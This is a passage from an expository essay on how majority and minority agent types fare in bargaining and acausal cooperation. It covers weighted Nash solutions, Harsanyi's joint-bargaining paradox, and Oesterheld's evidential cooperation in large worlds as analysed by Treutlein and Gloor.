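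A type with just over half the votes can take everything, whereas the same type gained nothing from its size in one-shot encounters under the Nash solution. The difference comes from the voting rule, which lets six voters take the pie without the agreement of the other four, while Bill can't get Rose's cap unless she hands it over. Decision theory matters here only because it leads the six to vote together.

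### When every agent must consent

Suppose a single agreement, which needs everyone's consent, sets the terms of all cross-type encounters, and without it all those encounters break down. The shares cancelled earlier because the Nash solution gave each side's gain equal weight, but a population of 900 majority agents and 100 minority agents might not do the same.

Nash's condition that symmetrical parties gain equally makes the weights equal. Without it, as Treutlein (2023) explains in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the other conditions leave a family of solutions. Each solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains, with each gain raised to a fixed power, the party's weight. A party with a higher weight gets better terms.

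Ehud Kalai, whose work on equal gains came up earlier, showed in another result of 1977 how such powers can arise. We replace each of two bargainers with a number of copies. All copies of the same bargainer get the same payoff, and all of them must consent. The ordinary Nash solution, with no special weights, then multiplies the gains of all the copies. In our population, with a pie of 2 in each encounter and x for the majority member, the product is

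(0.1x)^900 × (0.9(2 − x))^100.

As before, the factors 0.1 and 0.9 don't affect which x maximizes the product, but the exponents do. The maximum is at x = 1.8, where raising each majority member's gain by 1% would lower each minority member's by 9%. These two effects on the product balance because the majority has nine times as many members.

In general, x is 2m, the same split as under equal gains per head, because the total gain is 180 per round whatever the terms, and a product of 1,000 gains with a fixed total is largest when they are all equal. But unlike the equal-gains rule, this derivation doesn't need a common unit.

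In Bill and Rose's game, Bill keeps his cap with probability q = (3m − 2)/2 when the majority's share m is above two thirds. When m is between a half and two thirds, the solution is full cooperation, because Rose loses twice what Bill gains. The table gives q for majorities of different sizes.

| Majority's share | Chance that Bill keeps his cap, counting every agent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.05 |
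| 90% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.485 |

With a 90% majority, Bill gets 2.35 and Rose gets 1.3. The majority gets this large concession without threatening anyone or being more patient than the minority.

Treutlein gives a smaller example in which two of three players share a goal, so anything that benefits one benefits the other equally. The three must divide a surplus of 1 between that goal and the third player's. The Nash solution counts the shared goal twice and gives it two thirds. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives every player the same fraction of the most it could gain, splits the surplus evenly between the two goals. Treutlein thinks the even split is wrong, because the first two players would each have got a third if they had wanted different things, and he sees no reason for them to get less in total because they agree.

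### The cost of bargaining as one

John Harsanyi showed that being counted separately can also be an advantage when players divide something among themselves. Suppose three players share a pie and must all consent to the division. Under the Nash solution, each gets a third. If two of them merge into a single bargainer, each of the two remaining parties gets half. The players who merged then split their half equally and get a quarter each, less than if they had stayed apart. Harsanyi called this the joint-bargaining paradox because one would expect joining forces to make them stronger.

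If this applies to types, Unity could hurt the majority. The threat in the original worry required all majority members to act as one, but a majority that counts as one party loses the advantage of its numbers. The table shows what a majority member gets from a pie of 2 under each way of counting.

| | Minority counts as 100 | Minority counts as one |
|---|---|---|
| Majority counts as 900 | 1.8 | 1.998 |
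| Majority counts as one | 0.02 | 1 |

Each type would like to be counted as many agents and have the other type counted as one. But an agent can't choose how it is counted just by thinking of itself as an individual, because the right way to count depends on what the count represents.

One answer is that it represents independent refusals. If 900 agents can each veto the deal for their own reasons, a proposer has to satisfy 900 parties. But if their choices all move together, there is only one decision to refuse, and the type should count once. The other answer is that it represents gains. Each of the 900 agents still stands to gain, and those gains are no smaller because the agents never disagree. Treutlein's remark about the two players with a shared goal supports this answer.

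A simple model suggests that correlation doesn't settle the matter. Each day, one agent drawn at random from the whole population proposes terms for all cross-type encounters. If the other type refuses, every pie shrinks by 1% and the talks continue the next day. Each type acts as one and accepts any offer at least as good as waiting. Let V be what a majority member expects, as part of a pie of 2. A majority proposer must leave the minority 99% of the 2 − V it expects, and a minority proposer must leave the majority 99% of V. Therefore

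V = m[2 − 0.99(2 − V)] + (1 − m) × 0.99V,

which simplifies to V = 2m. With a 90% majority, V is 1.8. But if a coin decides each day which type will make the proposal, the chance m becomes 1/2 and V is 1. The agents are equally correlated in both versions. The majority does better in the first only because it makes nine proposals in ten.

So numbers can give a type better terms only if the procedure counts agents rather than types. The original worry involves neither kind of procedure. Agents with only source code to go on could imagine a general negotiation and follow its result, but they would first have to agree on which negotiation to imagine, and each type would prefer a different one.

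The majority's advantage also depends on what happens if the general talks fail. Suppose Bill and Rose could then make a private deal when they meet. Under the Nash solution they would split their pie evenly, so neither has any reason to accept less in the general agreement. Terms of 1.8 are possible only if the failure of the general agreement also prevents private ones. (Once 1.8 is in force, Bill and Rose can't both gain by leaving, since their pie is already fully divided. The same is true of an even split.)

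### Compromise without contact

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld proposes a general compromise among agents that never meet or exchange messages. The proposal assumes that the universe is very large and probably contains many agents who think much as we do. Their choices are then correlated with ours, even if they are too far away for either side to affect the other. Treutlein calls the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds.

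Oesterheld introduces the idea with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people, chosen because they reason alike, each receive a letter offering two options. A player can cooperate, which gives $2 to each of the other nineteen, or defect, which gives the player $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates but only $5 if everyone defects. Since the players are likely to choose alike, Oesterheld thinks they should cooperate.

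Distant agents are in a similar position if they care about what happens in one another's parts of the universe. For example, an agent who wants to reduce suffering may live where little suffering remains, while one who cares about art lives where both art and suffering are plentiful. Each could do a great deal for the other's values while giving up little of what it values itself. If the first agent does so, it has reason to expect that the second does too.

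Everyone in this exchange belongs to a single type because their choices are correlated. The majority and the minority now differ in what they value. The exchange is therefore a useful test of whether numbers can matter even when everyone has the same decision theory.

Oesterheld begins with a symmetric case. Each of n perfectly correlated agents can produce either u units of value for itself or b units for each of k agents picked at random. If everyone helps others, an agent has a k/n chance of being picked by each of the n agents, so it expects n × (k/n) × b = kb units. Helping is better when kb exceeds u. The number of agents cancels out, and each agent should give others' values as much weight as its own.

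### What weight common values should get

Real agents don't all face the same choice, so they need a common standard. Oesterheld proposes that everyone maximise the same weighted sum of all participants' utility functions. If each agent gave extra weight to its own values, it would sometimes take a gain of x for itself when it could have given another agent slightly more than x. They would all miss gains from trade as a result.

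Equal weights can be a bad deal for some. Oesterheld's example is a compromise between a beggar and a millionaire with different preferences. If their preferences count equally, the millionaire gives up half a fortune and gets almost nothing back. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same gain from compromise, but notes that some values are more common or have more powerful supporters. He suggests making the gains proportional to the resources that each value system's supporters bring. Common values would then get a larger total gain because more agents hold them.

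His reason is that otherwise holders of common values might not join. If someone who shares an agent's values is already taking part, the others may be promoting those values anyway, so the agent has less to gain by joining. This is the opposite of the worry that a minority will stay out. But if agents with the same values have strongly linked choices, none of them can stay out while the rest take part, just as two members of the linked six couldn't leave alone. Oesterheld's concern therefore applies mainly to agents who think that others with their values will take part whatever they do themselves.

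Treutlein models the compromise as a bargaining problem and gives an example in which three quarters of agents hold one value system and one quarter hold another. An agent that works for only one system produces 1 unit for it, but because of diminishing returns, an agent that splits its effort evenly produces about 0.71 units for each. If all agents work only for their own values, the common system gets an average of 0.75 units per agent and the rare one gets 0.25.

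| | Common values | Rare values |
|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Nash solution weighted by numbers (Treutlein) | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Nash solution with equal weights | 0.88 | 0.48 |

Treutlein weights each system's gain by how common its values are. Both systems then benefit from the compromise, but the rare one gets less than it would with equal weights. In this example, being common gives a system more to start with and also gives its gains more weight in the bargain. Only the extra weight is bargaining power in the sense of the original question, and it comes from Treutlein's choice of weights.

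The gains also depend on what agents believe about one another. An agent may take its own values as evidence that others share them, in which case it expects less from those who don't. If the two value systems are equally common and each side believes this, the compromise is worth 41% more to each side than working alone. If each side instead believes that three quarters of agents share its values, it expects to gain only about 5%, and if it believes that 90% do, it expects less than 1%. Stuart Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease". Treutlein finds that the gains shrink more slowly if returns diminish faster, as when utility grows with the logarithm of the resources invested.

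### When a minority should stay out

A minority may lose by joining if the compromise maximizes the sum of everyone's satisfaction. Suppose returns don't diminish, and each agent produces 1 unit for whichever value system it works for. Three times as many agents hold the common values, so each unit for those values adds three times as much to the sum. Everyone therefore works for the common values, and the rare ones get nothing instead of 0.25. With Treutlein's diminishing returns, maximizing the same sum would give the rare values 0.32, so their holders would still gain.

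Other ways of setting the weights can fail even when the two sides are equal in number. One popular method rescales each utility function so that all of them vary by the same amount over the possible outcomes. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players both get 0 if each pursues its own goals. The rescaled sum is highest when the first player gets −1 and the second gets 3, so the first player would do better to refuse. Treutlein therefore prefers to first choose an outcome that benefits everyone, such as the Nash solution, and then work out which weights would produce it.

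Some participants may also prefer to compromise only with each other. In another of his examples, three players get 3 each if they don't cooperate. Two of them can do a lot for others, but the third can do very little. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67. If the first two cooperated only with each other, they would get 5 each and the third would get 3. A value system could be in the third player's position if its supporters are few and can do little for others.

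Cooperation between others can even leave an agent worse off than if nobody cooperated. Treutlein describes two players who get 5 each by pursuing separate goals. Their work happens to benefit a third player, who gets 15. If the two instead pursue a goal they share, they get 8 each and the third player gets only 5. No agreement can both keep the first two from leaving and give the third player the 15 it had before. The third player can't protect itself by staying out, because the loss comes from what the other two do.

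Such compromises are still more stable than Hanson's pie. Treutlein proves that at least one stable outcome exists if each agent's contribution to another's utility doesn't depend on what the rest do. Hanson's voters don't meet this condition, because the effect of one vote depends on how the others vote. Treutlein also assumes that agents left out of a group may make efficient deals of their own but don't make threats. But stability doesn't guarantee the minority good terms. In the example where the third player can do little for anyone, giving that player 3 and the others 5 each is stable.

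Oesterheld gives the majority a reason not to exclude others so readily. If agents with common values adopt a rule that excludes a weaker group, this is evidence that correlated agents elsewhere are adopting rules that exclude agents with those common values. The argument is weaker if the majority knows its values are common almost everywhere, because it would then be excluded in few places.

### Whether majority and minority face the same decision

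Differences between participants could undermine the whole compromise. In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Lukas Gloor lists several that may arise, including how common participants' values are, how well others know those values and how easy the participants are to benefit. (MSR is Oesterheld's abbreviation for his proposal.) Cooperation without contact works only if the agents' decisions are similar enough for one agent's choice to be evidence about another's. An agent that joins because its values are common learns little from that decision about what an agent with rare values will do.

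Gloor thinks the compromise is still possible despite such differences. Agents can choose a general rule for whom to help, and the same rule may require different acts from agents in different positions. But they must really be following the same rule. He illustrates this with two imaginary value systems. Straightforwardists want much the same things as most other participants, while Complicatedists don't benefit from the projects that most participants favour.

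The Straightforwardists may be tempted by a crude rule, such as working on whatever benefits many value systems. The Complicatedists may fear being overlooked, and so take special care to help a value system even rarer than their own, hoping others will do the same for theirs. Gloor thinks both are mistaken, because each group chose its rule based on its own position and so can't infer that the other chose the same rule.

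An updateless agent might avoid this by choosing a rule as if it didn't know whether its values were common or rare. In an example from Oesterheld, two agents share a machine that will make either strawberry or vanilla cake. One agent values strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. Each can take a cake for itself or give the other agent a cake that is 20% larger. If they agree beforehand that all the cake will go to whoever likes it more, each expects 2.2 units of value, compared with 1.5 if both keep their own cake. But once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the agent that prefers strawberry gets nothing under the agreement and would have got 1 without it.

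The first agent would keep to the agreement if it were updateless, and a minority that learned too late that its values were rare might do so too. Gloor doubts that this would work for people. Even someone who has barely thought about the compromise probably has a rough idea of whether their values are common, and a small difference in these ideas may be enough to break the link between people's decisions. An agent that commits because it expects to be on the winning side can't assume that those who expect to lose will also commit.

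Complicatedists can also lose by being too trusting. They might support a project that most participants want, even though it does nothing for their own values or slightly harms them. They reason that if they are this conscientious, others will be too, and that someone better placed will help them in return. Gloor objects that if even the Complicatedists work on the majority's project without looking for ways to help rare values, they have little reason to expect agents who benefit from that project to look for them.

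He advises working on the majority's projects only when one is better placed to help with those than with anything else, and otherwise looking for chances to help rarer values. The CLR post calls its conclusions highly speculative. They concern humans, who have limited time and knowledge and may fool themselves about which rule they are following. Agents that could calculate the whole compromise exactly wouldn't make the Complicatedists' mistake, but they would still need to agree on how much weight to give numbers.
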